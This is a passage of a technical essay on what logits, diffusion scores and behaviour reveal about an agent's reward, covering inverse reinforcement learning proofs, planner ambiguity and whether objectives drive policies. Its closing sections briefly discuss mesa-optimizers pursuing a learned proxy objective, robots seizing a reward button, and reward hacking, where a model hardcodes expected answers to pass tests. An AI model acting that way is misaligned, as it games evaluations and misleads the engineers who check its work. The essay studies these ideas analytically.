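which depends on nothing but the class probabilities. Images A and B from the earlier table would both have an energy of −2.40, and the apparent difference in density would vanish. The energy would still contain more information than the highest probability alone, because it also registers how small the other probabilities are. Consider Liu and colleagues' two example images. With ten labels, an average logit of zero and nine equal runners-up, energies of −11.19 and −7.11 correspond to top probabilities of 0.99996 and 0.997. Those are close to the reported 1.0 and 0.99, so the class probabilities alone could account for an energy gap of that size.

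Architecture may explain why unfamiliar images tend to get higher energies. If an image contains few of the features the network has learned to detect, its feature vector may be short, which brings the logits closer together. For example, halving the centred logits of image A raises its energy from −2.40 to −1.47. This explanation can't hold for every kind of unfamiliar input, because Srinivas and Fleuret found that noise raised the logits. They suggest that the usual training algorithm implicitly favours functions with small gradients, and they show that favouring such functions can improve the implied density.

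Subtracting the average logit from each image's logits and rerunning the detection tests would show whether the common level contributes to the score's success. If the results stayed the same, energy detection would be a better way to use the class probabilities, and its success would be no evidence about the common level, which those probabilities leave undetermined.

### Token energy in a box-pushing game

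The same issue arises with language-model agents. In *Resolving Action Bottleneck*, He, Zhu and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train models on several tasks, including Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. At each turn the model writes some reasoning and then an action. In one 3-billion-parameter model, the action made up only about 4% of the tokens.

The energy at each token is minus the log-sum-exp of the next-token logits, computed here with a frozen copy of the model. During training, the current model attempts each puzzle several times. The average energy of action tokens had a rank correlation of 0.537 with the variance of the reward across those attempts. For reasoning tokens, the correlation was indistinguishable from zero.

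The variance is high when a model solves a puzzle on some attempts and fails on others, and low when it always succeeds or always fails. The correlation therefore links energy to uncertainty about the outcome, not to how good the outcome is. It doesn't show that token energy tracks the reward itself, as we would expect if the energy were the soft value of the position.

It also doesn't show that the information lies in the common level of the logits. He and colleagues interpret low energy as confidence, but adding the same constant to every logit changes the energy without affecting confidence. A better test is to compare energy with entropy, which depends only on the probabilities. He and colleagues did this indirectly, by using each quantity to decide which action tokens should count most in training. On WebShop, a simulated online store, the model trained with energy bought the right product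 in 36.7% of episodes and the one trained with entropy in 30.9%. They attribute the gap to the magnitude of the logits, which entropy discards.

That is the most direct evidence so far that the level of the logits is informative, though it is weak. If one treats the 256 episodes in each evaluation as independent, the gap is about 1.4 standard errors, which could easily be chance. Energy and entropy also weigh unlikely tokens differently, so a real gap needn't come from the common level. The argument about average logits applies less well here, because the optimizers usually used for language models rescale each weight's update separately, so the updates to the weight vectors no longer cancel. The level of a language model's logits could be informative or an accident of training.

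### Scores and the energies behind them

Diffusion models, which generate images, video and robot plans, avoid much of this ambiguity. Training adds random noise to real examples and teaches a network to remove it. To generate something new, the model starts from pure noise and removes it step by step. The network's output at noise level $t$ approximates the *score*, which is the gradient of the log-density of the noisy data:

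$$s(x,t) = \nabla_x \log p_t(x) = -\nabla_x E_t(x).$$

The score at each point is a vector that gives the direction in which the data become more common, and how quickly. Since $Z$ doesn't depend on $x$, it drops out of the gradient. Integrating the score along a path from one image to another gives the difference in their log-densities. The score therefore determines the energy at each noise level up to a single constant, whereas a classifier leaves an arbitrary offset in the energy of each image.

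This works only if the network's arrows are the gradient of *some* function. A field of arrows with this property is called conservative. For a smooth field defined everywhere, the test is whether its Jacobian, the table of partial derivatives, is symmetric:

$$\frac{\partial s_i}{\partial x_j} = \frac{\partial s_j}{\partial x_i} \quad \text{for all } i, j.$$

In two dimensions, the field $(-x_1, -x_2)$ passes the test for having an energy function, because the derivative of its first component with respect to $x_2$ equals the derivative of its second with respect to $x_1$ (both are 0). The field points towards the origin, and its energy is $(x_1^2 + x_2^2)/2$, which describes a bell curve. Adding a rotation gives the field $(-x_1 - 0.5x_2,\; -x_2 + 0.5x_1)$, which fails the test because the two derivatives are −0.5 and 0.5. Integrating this field once counterclockwise around a circle of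 radius 1 gives $\pi$. If the field had an energy function, the log-density would have to be $\pi$ higher at the end of the circle than at the start, which is impossible because they are the same point.

The architecture of an unconstrained network does not guarantee that it will pass the test. For colour images of 32 by 32 pixels, the condition amounts to about 4.7 million equations at every point. A perfectly trained network would satisfy all of them because the true score is a gradient, but real networks make errors, and those errors need not be gradients.

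A model with such errors can still produce good samples. Suppose a sampler repeatedly takes small steps along the two-dimensional field above, with the right amount of random noise added. The rotation only moves points around circles of constant density, so the sampler still produces the same bell curve. Two models can therefore generate identical data even when only one has an energy function.

The difference matters when one wants to learn something from the field itself. *On gauge freedom, conservativity and intrinsic dimensionality estimation in diffusion models* (2024) describes a small experiment with data on a two-dimensional plane inside a five-dimensional space. In theory, one can recover the data's dimension from the trained field, because three of five computed quantities should grow without limit and the other two should level off. This happened with a network built to be conservative.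 With an unconstrained network, all five levelled off, so they didn't indicate the data's dimension. This toy example doesn't establish how far large image models depart from being conservative. Engineers can guarantee that a model is conservative by having the network output a single energy and using its gradient as the score.

### A reward from two diffusion models

The energy of a single diffusion model describes which data are common, and much of this is unrelated to any goal. *Extracting Reward Functions from Diffusion Models* (Nuti, Franzmeyer and Henriques, 2023) therefore compares a base model with an expert model. In the main setting, both models generate whole trajectories, or sequences of states and actions. The base model learned from aimless or low-quality behaviour, and the expert model learned from high-reward behaviour.

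Suppose the expert's density is the base density times the exponential of some function $\rho$. This is the optimal policy from the derivation of direct preference optimization, with the base model as the reference and $\beta = 1$. Taking logarithms and then gradients gives

$$\nabla_x\, \rho(x,t) = s_{\text{expert}}(x,t) - s_{\text{base}}(x,t).$$

Nuti and colleagues call $\rho$ the relative reward of the two models. They prove that the difference in scores is the only addition to the base model that reproduces the expert's entire denoising process. If both fields are conservative, the difference is the gradient of a reward that is unique up to an additive constant.

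As in direct preference optimization, changing the reference can reverse the reward. Suppose the expert's outputs and the base model's outputs are both normally distributed with standard deviation 1, with the expert's centred on 1 and the base model's on 0. The scores are $1 - x$ and $-x$, their difference is 1, and the relative reward is $x$, so larger outputs always get a higher reward. If the base model is centred on 2 instead, the difference is −1 and the relative reward is $-x$. Neither reward peaks at 1, where the expert's outputs are most common, because that peak depends on the base model as well as the reward.

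Since real networks may not be conservative, an exact $\rho$ may not exist. Nuti and colleagues train a separate network for $\rho$ by minimizing the squared distance between its gradient and the difference in scores. This gives the closest field that comes from a reward. For two models that differ only by the rotation in the earlier example, the learned reward would be flat if the error is averaged over the bell curve. That is reasonable, since the rotation didn't affect what the model generated.

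The first test used mazes. The base model had learned from exploratory paths and the expert from paths towards a goal, and the extracted reward was highest around the goal. The second test used simulated walking and running tasks, where steering a poor base model with the extracted reward significantly improved its performance. The third test compared Stable Diffusion, an image generator, with a version modified to avoid harmful content, and the extracted function gave lower values to images of violence and hate.

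The maze result is the most informative about reward recovery, because the researchers knew where the goal was and could check the recovered reward against it. The improvement in walking is closer to guaranteed, since $\rho$ is defined as whatever turns the base model into the expert. It shows that the separate network learned this difference well enough to be useful, but not that the expert computes a reward when it acts. Nuti and colleagues describe the function from the image generators only as "reward-like". It summarizes how the two generators' outputs differ, and such a function would exist for any two generators with conservative scores, whatever the reason for the difference.

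## Proofs of what behaviour cannot reveal about reward

The inversion formula returns a reward for any softmax policy, but it needs a value function that the policy doesn't supply. Several proofs establish how much of the reward this leaves undetermined. They differ in what they assume an observer already knows about how the environment responds to actions, how random the policy is, and what rule turns rewards into actions. An observer who knows nothing about that rule can't exclude any reward.

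### Rewards that make any policy optimal

Inverse reinforcement learning is the attempt to infer a reward function from behaviour. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, characterized all the rewards for which a given policy is optimal, without an entropy bonus. Suppose the reward depends only on the state, and write $P(s' \mid s,a)$ for the probability that action $a$ leads from $s$ to $s'$. A policy that takes action $\pi(s)$ in state $s$ is then optimal exactly if

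$$\sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,\pi(s))\,V^\pi(s') \;\ge\; \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,V^\pi(s') \quad \text{for all } s, a.$$

Oh's lecture slides, *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show that the current state's reward drops out of the comparison between actions because it is the same whichever action the policy takes. If every state has the same reward, every state also has the same value. All actions are then equally good, so any policy passes the test for optimality, including one that drains the robot's battery whenever it can.

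In *Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Kim, Shiragur and colleagues (2021) argue that this example wrongly suggests rewards can never be identified. With an entropy bonus, an agent with a constant reward can gain only by acting more randomly. The can-collecting robot with $\alpha = 1$ and $\gamma = 0.5$ would then recharge 29.5% of the time at low charge. The soft-optimal robot recharges 41.5% of the time, so an observer who knows the temperature can rule out the constant reward.

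### Potential shaping

A subtler ambiguity survives the entropy bonus. Take any function $\Phi$ of the state, called a potential, which is zero wherever the task ends, and define

$$r'(s,a,s') = r(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

Along a path $s_0, s_1, \dots, s_n$, the added rewards sum to

$$\sum_{t=0}^{n-1} \gamma^t\big[\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big] = \gamma^n\,\Phi(s_n) - \Phi(s_0),$$

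because every intermediate term cancels. As the path gets longer, $\gamma^n$ shrinks to zero and only $-\Phi(s_0)$ remains. That number depends on where the agent starts and not on what it does, so all Q-values in a state shift by the same amount and the best action stays the best. The soft Q-values shift in the same way, which is a logit shift, so a softmax policy doesn't change either.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, proved this for optimal policies. Conversely, they showed that without further assumptions about the environment, any change to the reward other than shaping or multiplication by a positive number may make a policy optimal that was suboptimal under the original reward.

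The log-probability reward is the designer's reward shaped with $\Phi = V$, yet retraining on the two rewards gave different policies once the robot's dock had failed. This is consistent with the theorem because the shaping term $\gamma\,\Phi(s')$ depends on where an action leads. With a working dock, the shaped reward for recharging is 0 + 0.5 × 3.96 − 2.86 = −0.88. With a broken dock the battery stays low, so the shaped reward should become 0 + 0.5 × 2.86 − 2.86 = −1.43. A reward table that lists only states and actions keeps the old −0.88, which is correct only for a working dock.

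Watching the robot learn may not reveal its rewards either. Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* compares a learner that receives shaping rewards with one that doesn't but starts with its Q-values raised by $\Phi$. Both make the same updates throughout training, and they behave indistinguishably under a broad category of policies. If a learner seeks charged batteries from the start, the cause may be its rewards or only its initial Q-values.

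### What each kind of data leaves open

Actions are only one source of evidence about reward. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) consider several others and ask which changes to the reward would leave even unlimited data unchanged.

Skalse and colleagues let the reward depend on the next state, which adds another ambiguity. When the robot searches at low charge, the battery dies half the time. The reward is −3 if it dies and 2 if it doesn't, for an average of −0.5. Changing these rewards to 9 and −10 keeps the average the same, so the Q-values don't change. They call this kind of change redistribution.

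| Data | Changes to the reward that leave the data the same |
|---|---|
| Q-values, ordinary or soft | Redistribution |
| Softmax policy with known temperature | Redistribution and potential shaping |
| All optimal actions in every state | Any change that keeps exactly those actions optimal |
| Exact total reward of each complete path | Shaping with $\Phi = 0$ at the start, and changes to transitions that never occur |
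| Noisy comparisons of complete paths | As above, but $\Phi$ can be any constant at the start |
| Noisy comparisons of path segments | Changes to impossible transitions only |
| Error-free comparisons of path segments | At least positive rescaling; in some environments, much more |

The "noisy" rows assume that people choose by the Bradley–Terry rule, under which they pick the better path more often when its lead is larger. Their error rate therefore measures the size of the gap, which makes their choices more informative than error-free ones. Someone who never errs would choose a path worth 2 points over a path worth 1, and would make the same choice if the better path were worth 200. Skalse and colleagues warn that inferring the gap from errors depends heavily on the exact form of the noise.

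Some ambiguity is harmless, because most of these sources are sufficient to compute an optimal policy for the same environment. Error-free comparisons are an exception, because they reveal only the order of rewards, and the value of a gamble also depends on their sizes. For example, an even chance of 3 or 0 is better than a sure 1, but an even chance of 1.5 or 0 is worse, even though the order of the three rewards is the same.

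Ambiguity about the reward matters much more when the environment changes. Suppose an older battery dies on 90% of searches at low charge. The designer's rewards of −3 and 2 now average −2.5, while the alternative rewards of 9 and −10 average 7.1. Skalse and colleagues prove that wherever the dynamics differ, a reward consistent with the old Q-values can have any average in the new environment. The result also applies to anything that can be computed from Q-values, including a policy. It requires rewards that depend on the next state, so it would not hold for a reward table with one number per state and action.

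### When a second environment settles the reward

A change in the environment can also help an observer recover the reward. Suppose the reward depends only on the state and action, and an observer sees the soft-optimal robot at low charge before and after the dock breaks. With the dock broken, the robot waits 47.1% of the time and recharges 28.6%. Both actions now leave the battery low, so they have the same future value, and the log-ratio of their probabilities, 0.50, is the difference between their immediate rewards.

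With a working dock, the robot waits 39.4% of the time and recharges 41.5%, a log-ratio of −0.05. The drop of 0.55 must be the discounted advantage of a full battery:

$$\gamma\,[V(\text{high}) - V(\text{low})] = 0.55, \qquad V(\text{high}) - V(\text{low}) = 1.10.$$

That leaves one unknown number instead of two. The inversion formula then gives all five rewards up to a common constant.

Cao and colleagues prove more generally that an agent's policies in two environments, or under two discount factors, determine the reward up to a constant if the two differ enough for the corresponding linear equations to have only one solution up to a constant. The observer must know the temperature, both sets of dynamics and both discount factors, and the agent must be optimal for the same reward each time. If the two environments are nearly alike, small errors in the estimated probabilities can cause large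 errors in the inferred reward.

The second environment also lets the observer test assumptions such as the discount factor. With only one environment, the formula returns a reward for any discount factor the observer assumes, but with both docks, an observer who assumed 0.9 instead of 0.5 would find that no reward fits the two policies.

Economists faced the same problem in models like Rust's. In 2002, Thierry Magnac and David Thesmar showed that choice data determine utilities only after the economist fixes the distribution of the shocks, the discount factor and the utility of one reference option in every state. Setting the robot's reward for waiting to zero at both charge levels recovers the designer's rewards minus 0.5, because the designer gave waiting the same reward at both. Setting the reward for searching to zero instead gives 1.13 for recharging and 0.37 for waiting at low charge,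 so recharging seems rewarding in itself. Both reward functions fit the robot's behaviour in its ordinary environment perfectly.

A deadline can substitute for a second environment if the reward stays the same over time. An agent with one step left acts only on the immediate reward, while an agent with many steps left also takes into account where it will end up. The change in its behaviour therefore lets an observer distinguish the immediate reward from the value of the states it reaches. Kim and colleagues analysed this case for deterministic environments, and Cao and colleagues extended the analysis to stochastic ones.

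The proof sets up one linear equation for each possible path. In an example with three states, three paths of length seven visit states A, B and C (3, 2, 2), (3, 3, 1) and (4, 3, 0) times. These three sets of counts are linearly independent, so the equations determine the three unknown values up to a constant. Cao and colleagues also prove that this method works only if, at some horizon, every state can be reached from the start in the same number of steps.

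### Whether text can supply the variation

Text generation fails that condition because a text ten tokens longer than the prompt appears only at the tenth step. Neither Kim et al. nor Cao et al. discuss text, but the consequence is the same as in the two-step example, where moving reward from the first token to the second did not change the policy.

Kim and colleagues prove that if the dynamics are deterministic and there is one starting state, the policy determines the total reward of every path up to a shared constant. A path's probability is then proportional to the exponential of its total reward, so two reward functions that produce the same probabilities can differ in total reward only by a constant. They give a counterexample to show that this can fail when the dynamics are random. If every action leads to a random state, an agent can't steer towards a state worth 10 extra points,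 so it behaves the same with or without them. The tokens a language model chooses fully determine its text, so the total reward of a whole text is easy to recover for a fixed prompt.

To recover rewards for single tokens, one would need two policies that are optimal for the same token rewards under different conditions. Cutting a model's answers short doesn't produce a second such policy, because the trained network doesn't re-optimize for the shorter length. Mentioning a length limit in the prompt may change the model's behaviour, but the prompt is part of the state, so one would have to assume that the rewards are the same with and without the limit. Tools and conversation partners add dynamics beyond appending tokens, so a working search tool and a broken one could provide the two conditions. But an engineer would still have to train a separate model with each tool, on the same reward.

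Another option is to restrict what the reward can depend on. If a token's reward depended only on the token itself, the same few unknowns would recur in millions of texts, and the total rewards would give more than enough equations to solve for them. Real models would almost certainly violate those equations, since a word's value depends on its context. Letting the reward depend on the whole text so far avoids this problem but restores the original ambiguity.

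In *Generalist Reward Models*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2025) treat a language model's logits as soft Q-values and acknowledge that even full knowledge of the expert's policy would not reveal the true reward. They instead bound the error in comparing two answers to the same prompt. Suppose the model's log-probability for each token is within $\varepsilon$ of the expert's. The log-probability of an $H$-token answer is then off by at most $H\varepsilon$, and the difference between two such answers by at most $2H\varepsilon$. The predicted preference is the logistic function of $\alpha$ times this difference. Since the logistic function has a slope of at most 1/4, the prediction is off by at most $\alpha H\varepsilon/2$. With 100 tokens, $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $\alpha = 1$, this bound is 0.5, which would allow a true preference of 90% to be predicted as 40%.

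The theorem also assumes that the expert is soft-optimal for the true reward. Since any distribution over texts is soft-optimal for its own log-probabilities, the "true reward" for a model trained on internet text may measure only how common a text is.

### One policy, several planners

The results so far assume that the observer knows how the agent turns rewards into actions. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop this assumption. They define a planner as a function $p$ that takes a reward function $R$ and returns a policy. The planner includes all of the agent's rationality and biases. The observer sees only the policy $\pi$ and has to find a pair $(p, R)$ with $p(R) = \pi$.

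For any policy $\pi$ and any reward, such a planner exists, because a planner can return $\pi$ whatever the reward is. The table gives four pairs for the robot that always searches at high charge and recharges at low charge.

| Planner | Reward |
|---|---|
| Rational: maximizes total reward | The designer's, with −3 for a rescue |
| Anti-rational: minimizes total reward | The designer's with every sign reversed, so +3 for a rescue |
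| Greedy: maximizes immediate reward | 1 for whatever the robot does, 0 for anything else |
| Indifferent: returns the same policy for every reward | 0 everywhere |

Observing the robot in more environments can't distinguish the top two rows. Even if the dock breaks, minimizing the reversed reward leads to the same actions as maximizing the original. But a person trying to help the robot would prevent rescues under one description and arrange them under the other. Armstrong and Mindermann also apply an earlier result by Everitt and colleagues that, for any policy a helper adopts, some reward function makes its loss at least half the worst possible loss.

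One might hope that the intended pair is the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs an object. Their argument has three steps:

1. Applying a planner to its reward produces the policy, and that takes only a short instruction. No compatible pair can therefore be much simpler than the policy itself.
2. A few short instructions turn the policy into the greedy or the indifferent pair. These pairs are therefore close to the minimum.
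3. Reversing the sign of the reward and having the planner reverse it back is also short. The pair $(-p, -R)$ is therefore about as simple as $(p, R)$.

They also argue that the pair people would consider reasonable for a human is more complex than the minimum, because it has to specify which actions express preferences and which are mistakes. A preference for simplicity would then favour the degenerate pairs over the reasonable one, and would hardly distinguish the reasonable one from its reverse.

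Even in chess, which looks like a counterexample, an indifferent planner can be almost as short as the rational one, because it can contain the search for a win as a subroutine. A table of moves for every position is far longer than the description "search for a win", but Kolmogorov complexity counts only the length of a program, and the shortest program that produces the table may be the search itself.

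The argument depends on the programming language. Armstrong and Mindermann note that one could design a language in which the intended pair has the code "0" and every other pair has an extremely long one. They therefore present the simplicity results as semi-formal claims about reasonable languages. The sign-reversal result is the most secure, because almost any usable language can express a minus sign briefly.

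Armstrong and Mindermann propose adding normative assumptions, which are assumptions about the planner or the reward that observation alone can't justify. They infer that people must already share such assumptions, because people often agree about when someone is acting irrationally. Evans and colleagues assumed a short list of possible biases, such as short-sighted planning, and inferred the biases and the preferences together. Such methods get a definite answer because they exclude most planners before looking at the behaviour.

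When the agent is a machine, researchers have more evidence than its behaviour. If they know the training algorithm and training reached the optimum, they know the planner and have only the training reward left to find. They can also examine the mechanism. The indifferent description is wrong for the planning robot, which uses its stored rewards to choose actions, but it fits the robot with the two-row table.

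Even full knowledge of the mechanism doesn't determine the sign of the reward. An engineer can describe the same machine as maximizing the stored numbers or as minimizing their negatives. The choice doesn't affect predictions of the machine's behaviour, but deciding what would benefit a person requires a further assumption, for example that people usually move towards what they want.

### Assuming the wrong planner

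Most methods assume one planner and rely on it being close enough. Skalse and colleagues list such assumptions among the limitations of their own theorems, since human demonstrations are rarely optimal or exactly softmax. Skalse and Abate have since studied the problem directly, in work that includes *Partial Identifiability And Misspecification In Inverse Reinforcement Learning*.

A small error in the observer's model of the robot can mislead. Suppose the robot applies softmax to its ordinary Q-values, as in the version that recharges 47% of the time, but the observer assumes that it is soft-optimal. Both are standard models of noisy behaviour, and Skalse and colleagues prove that they leave exactly the same ambiguity about the reward when the observer picks the right one. Here the observer has the wrong model and sees the robot with both docks, which would normally be enough to determine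 the reward.

The calculation correctly recovers the differences between the three rewards at low charge. With the constant chosen to match those rewards, it gives 2.48 for searching and 0.98 for waiting at high charge, where the designer's rewards are 2 and 0.5. The observer would conclude that the designer gives the robot a reward of about 0.48 per step for having a charged battery, although the battery is only a means of collecting cans.

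Comparing the two environments would barely reveal the mistake. The equations that should agree are off by about 0.002 in log-probability, and detecting that would take an enormous number of observations. Although the same comparison easily exposed a wrong discount factor, passing it is weak evidence that the observer has the right planner.

### What each set of assumptions recovers

In the middle five rows, the observer knows the temperature, the dynamics and the discount factor, and the reward function assigns one number to each state-action pair.

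| What the observer assumes | What behaviour then determines | What stays free |
|---|---|---|
| An optimal policy without an entropy bonus | Which actions are optimal | Every reward that keeps them optimal, including a constant one |
| A soft-optimal policy in one environment | Differences between soft Q-values in each state | One number per state |
| The same, with one action's reward known in every state | All other rewards | Nothing, if the known rewards are right |
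| The same reward in two sufficiently different environments | All rewards up to a constant | One constant |
| A fixed reward, a deadline and sufficiently varied paths | All rewards up to a constant | One constant |
| Text generation from one prompt | Total rewards of complete texts, up to a constant | How each total divides among tokens |
| An unknown planner | Nothing about the reward | Every reward |
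| An unknown planner and a preference for simplicity | No unique reward | At least the sign of the reward, and the choice between intended and degenerate pairs |

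## When an objective describes a policy and when it drives it

Even if an observer resolved all this ambiguity and identified the one reward function that fits a policy, they would not know whether the policy pursues it. Philosophers and AI researchers disagree about what more the observer would need. Some think the objective must be found stored inside the system. Others think that predicting the system's behaviour well enough is all it takes for an objective to be real.

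### The triviality argument

As with language models, a network with random weights is soft-optimal for some reward. If an untrained network controlled the can-collecting robot, it might search 30% of the time at low charge, wait 45% and recharge 25%. The inversion formula with $\alpha = 1$ and $V = 0$ would then give rewards of −1.20 for searching, −0.80 for waiting and −1.39 for recharging. A robot trained on the designer's rewards fits the rewards recovered from its own policy no better than the untrained robot fits these.

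The existence of an implicit reward therefore can't distinguish systems that have goals from systems that have none. For policies that give every action some probability,

$$\frac{P(\text{some reward fits} \mid \text{the system has goals})}{P(\text{some reward fits} \mid \text{the system has no goals})} = \frac{1}{1},$$

and evidence with a ratio of one leaves the odds where they were.

This argument concerns only whether a reward exists, and the content of a recovered reward may still be informative. If a chess policy's reward depended on little except checkmate, that would tell us a lot about the policy. But the inversion formula need not produce such an informative reward. For the untrained network, it returns a reward as arbitrary as the network's output.

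In 2018 the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah made a similar argument about utility functions. He was responding to coherence arguments, which hold that an agent whose choices don't maximize expected utility is wasting opportunities by its own standards. Some people concluded that any sufficiently intelligent system must have goals. Shah's counterexample is a utility function much like the greedy planner's reward in Armstrong and Mindermann's argument. It gives 1 for whatever the system does after a given history and 0 for anything else. A robot that only twitches maximizes this function perfectly. (If actions can end the task, the function must also give 0 forever after the first departure. Otherwise a language model might gain by refusing to finish its text and collecting more points.)

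*Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* reduces the original argument to two premises: any behaviour maximizes some utility function, and not all behaviour is goal-directed. It accepts the argument as sound but says that it misses an important connection between coherence and goals.

Part of that connection is visible in what the utility function takes as input. Someone who pays a penny to swap an apple for a cherry, another to swap the cherry for a banana, and a third to get the apple back has lost three cents. No utility function of only the fruit and the money fits these choices, but some function of the entire history always does, because the person may simply like histories with three trades in them. A utility function over 1,000 outcomes replaces a list of 499,500 pairwise choices with 1,000 numbers, but Shah's function needs an entry for every history,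 so it doesn't shorten the description.

Grace (2021) argues against Shah's conclusion in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*. One version of this reply is that if training grades outcomes, a system that keeps paying pennies to end up back where it started will score badly, so training will tend to remove the habit. That seems right, but the argument then depends on how people train AI systems. Shah accepts that there may be good arguments of this kind, and denies only that the mathematics of utility provides one.

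### Looking for the objective inside

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) defines an optimizer by its internal structure. A system is an optimizer if it searches through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score high on an objective function "explicitly represented within the system". A training algorithm is an optimizer because it searches for network weights that score well. If the network it produces is also an optimizer, the paper calls it a mesa-optimizer. The base objective is the criterion used in training, and the mesa-objective is the criterion the network uses in its own search.

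"Risks from Learned Optimization" gives a bottle cap as an example of something that doesn't meet its definition of an optimizer. The cap keeps water in the bottle but runs no search itself, since the person who designed it did the searching.

"Risks from Learned Optimization" also defines a system's behavioural objective as whatever perfect inverse reinforcement learning would recover from its behaviour. Even a bottle cap arguably has one, though it may only be to behave like a bottle cap. In the terms used here, a behavioural objective is descriptive, while a mesa-objective is one kind of operative objective.

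The difference matters most when circumstances change. Suppose engineers reward a network for reaching doors in mazes where every door is red. "Reach a door" and "reach something red" fit its behaviour equally well. In a maze with blue doors and red furniture, a mesa-optimizer will pursue its mesa-objective, and the base objective no longer affects its actions.

There is no obvious point at which an objective stops being "explicitly represented." The planning robot stores the reward for a rescue, −3. A programmer could instead do some of the arithmetic in advance and store only the expected reward of searching at low charge, −0.5, or do all of it and store the Q-values of 0.7, 1.3 and 1.6, so that the robot just picks the largest. All three versions make the same choice in the ordinary office, and each compares options using stored numbers.

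The definition, read literally, covers even a network that computes logits and returns the highest-scoring token, because that is a search over outputs for a high score. The network's objective would then be its own logits, so the triviality argument would apply again. Hubinger and colleagues clearly mean something more demanding, such as a network that predicts the outcomes of several plans and picks among them, but their definition doesn't specify how much of this a system must do.

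Comparing the two objectives is also less simple than it sounds. As *An observation about Hubinger et al.’s framework for learned optimization* points out, a base objective scores whole systems while a mesa-objective scores the outputs of one system, so it is unclear what it means for them to agree. A commenter on the post suggests a repair for the common case where the base objective $f$ averages a score $u$ over tasks:

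$$f(m) = \mathbb{E}_x\big[u(x, m(x))\big].$$

Here $m(x)$ is what the system $m$ does on task $x$. One can then compare $u$ with the mesa-objective task by task. This works for many training objectives, but it does not help if the network has no separate mesa-objective.

Another commenter observes that robots are made of atoms and that utility functions belong to people's abstract models of robots. The planner's −3 is physically a pattern of charges in a memory chip, and it counts as a penalty only because of how the program uses it. If so, even the clearest case of explicit representation depends on what the stored number does.

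Hubinger and colleagues assume that search gives a system enough structure to have a coherent objective, but they say in a footnote that search may be neither necessary nor sufficient for one.

### What reward does in training

One might expect the reward function to be the obvious candidate for what a policy trained by reinforcement learning pursues. In 2022 the AI researcher Alex Turner argued that it usually isn't. His argument concerns policy gradient methods that don't use a model of the environment, such as PPO. In the simplest of them, each update is

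$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \eta\, r\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s),$$

where $\theta$ stands for the network's parameters and $\eta$ for the size of the step. Suppose the parameters are just two logits, both actions start at 50%, and the policy tries the first action and gets a reward of 1. With $\eta = 0.5$, the first logit rises by 0.25 and the second falls by 0.25, so the first action's probability rises to 62%. The reward has scaled the change and has no further part in the calculation. Nothing in the update requires the network to represent reward, and the policy can act without it.

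Turner imagines a person pressing a reward button each time a robot puts trash in a bin. Training strengthens the computations that led to success, and those are probably about trash. If the robot later learns how the button works, it has no particular reason to seize the button. Turner calls a system a "reward optimizer" only if it reliably prefers getting the reward without completing the task over completing the task without getting the reward. This definition is behavioural, so a system could meet it without storing a reward anywhere.

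Turner argues that selecting policies for high reward need not produce policies that seek reward, because training selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. In the maze, that includes reaching doors and reaching red things. Some algorithms provably find the most rewarding policy, even when it involves pressing the button, but the proofs require the learner to explore far more thoroughly than any real robot could.

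Critics say the argument covers only a narrow class of learners and people apply it much too widely. Turner has also withdrawn part of the argument. He had reasoned that a system early in training wouldn't have learned about reward, so there would be no reward-seeking computations to strengthen. But language models are trained on text about reward before reinforcement learning begins. He now thinks reward-seeking is more likely than he did in 2022, though he still predicts that ordinary training won't produce it spontaneously.

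Familiar cases of "reward hacking" don't show whether an objective drives a policy or only describes it. A model that writes the expected answers into its code to pass a test gets a high reward in a way the engineers didn't intend. It might be pursuing the reward, a passing test, or the appearance of success, and these nearly always occurred together in training.

### The case for taking descriptions seriously

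The philosopher Daniel Dennett thought the search for a stored objective was a mistake. To take the intentional stance towards something is to predict its behaviour by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. In Dennett's view, anything we can predict this way, reliably and in great detail, is a believer in the fullest sense.

Opponents accused Dennett of wanting the convenience of talking about beliefs without saying whether they exist. *Real Patterns* (Dennett, 1991) answers by comparing beliefs to centres of gravity. A centre of gravity is an abstract point, and nobody expects to find it by cutting an object open. One could also define the centre of the smallest sphere around all the socks Dennett ever lost. Both points have the same metaphysical status, but the sock point is useless, while Dennett holds that centres of gravity are real because they are good abstract objects.

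His main illustration is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that turn on and off by a simple rule. One small pattern, the glider, moves one square diagonally every four steps. Predicting a grid of a million cells for 400 steps takes 400 million cell updates, but predicting where an undisturbed glider will be takes one division. Gliders are not part of the game's rule, but they still exist, and someone who tracked only cells would miss them.

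Dennett thought that beliefs and desires were patterns of this sort. In a passage reproduced in Lancaster University's *The intentional stance*, he contrasts an Earthling who predicts people's behavior from what they want with a Martian who charts their physical paths. Both predict correctly, but the Earthling's success would look like a miracle to the Martian. The Earthling succeeds because people find other ways to get what they want when circumstances change. A person who wants to be home for dinner will take the bus if the car won't start, so the Earthling's prediction still holds even though the physical events are very different.

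Functionalists, who define mental states by what they do, similarly reject the demand for a stored representation. Dennett reported that a programmer had described a rival's chess program as thinking it should get its queen out early. The description was true and useful to an opponent, though the habit resulted from many other rules acting together and no line of the code stated it. Most people are also confident that other people have goals, although nobody has found a goal written down in a brain. If we denied that a neural network had goals because no one could point to them, we would have to deny that people have goals too.

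A useful description does not necessarily reveal a goal. *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* proposes that the intentional stance is justified only when it unifies behaviours that no single mechanism covers. A hungry animal looks for food in many ways and in response to many signals. No single chemical mechanism covers just those behaviours, so "it wants food" unifies facts that would be separate in a physiological account. A thermostat can also be described as wanting the room to be at 65 degrees Fahrenheit, but a single mechanism, which closes a switch when the room is cold, already covers everything it does.

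### Three tests

Much of this dispute is easier to handle if we ask what a proposed objective lets an observer do. The observer might use it to describe the policy more briefly, predict behaviour in situations they haven't seen, or find where to intervene and so redirect the policy.

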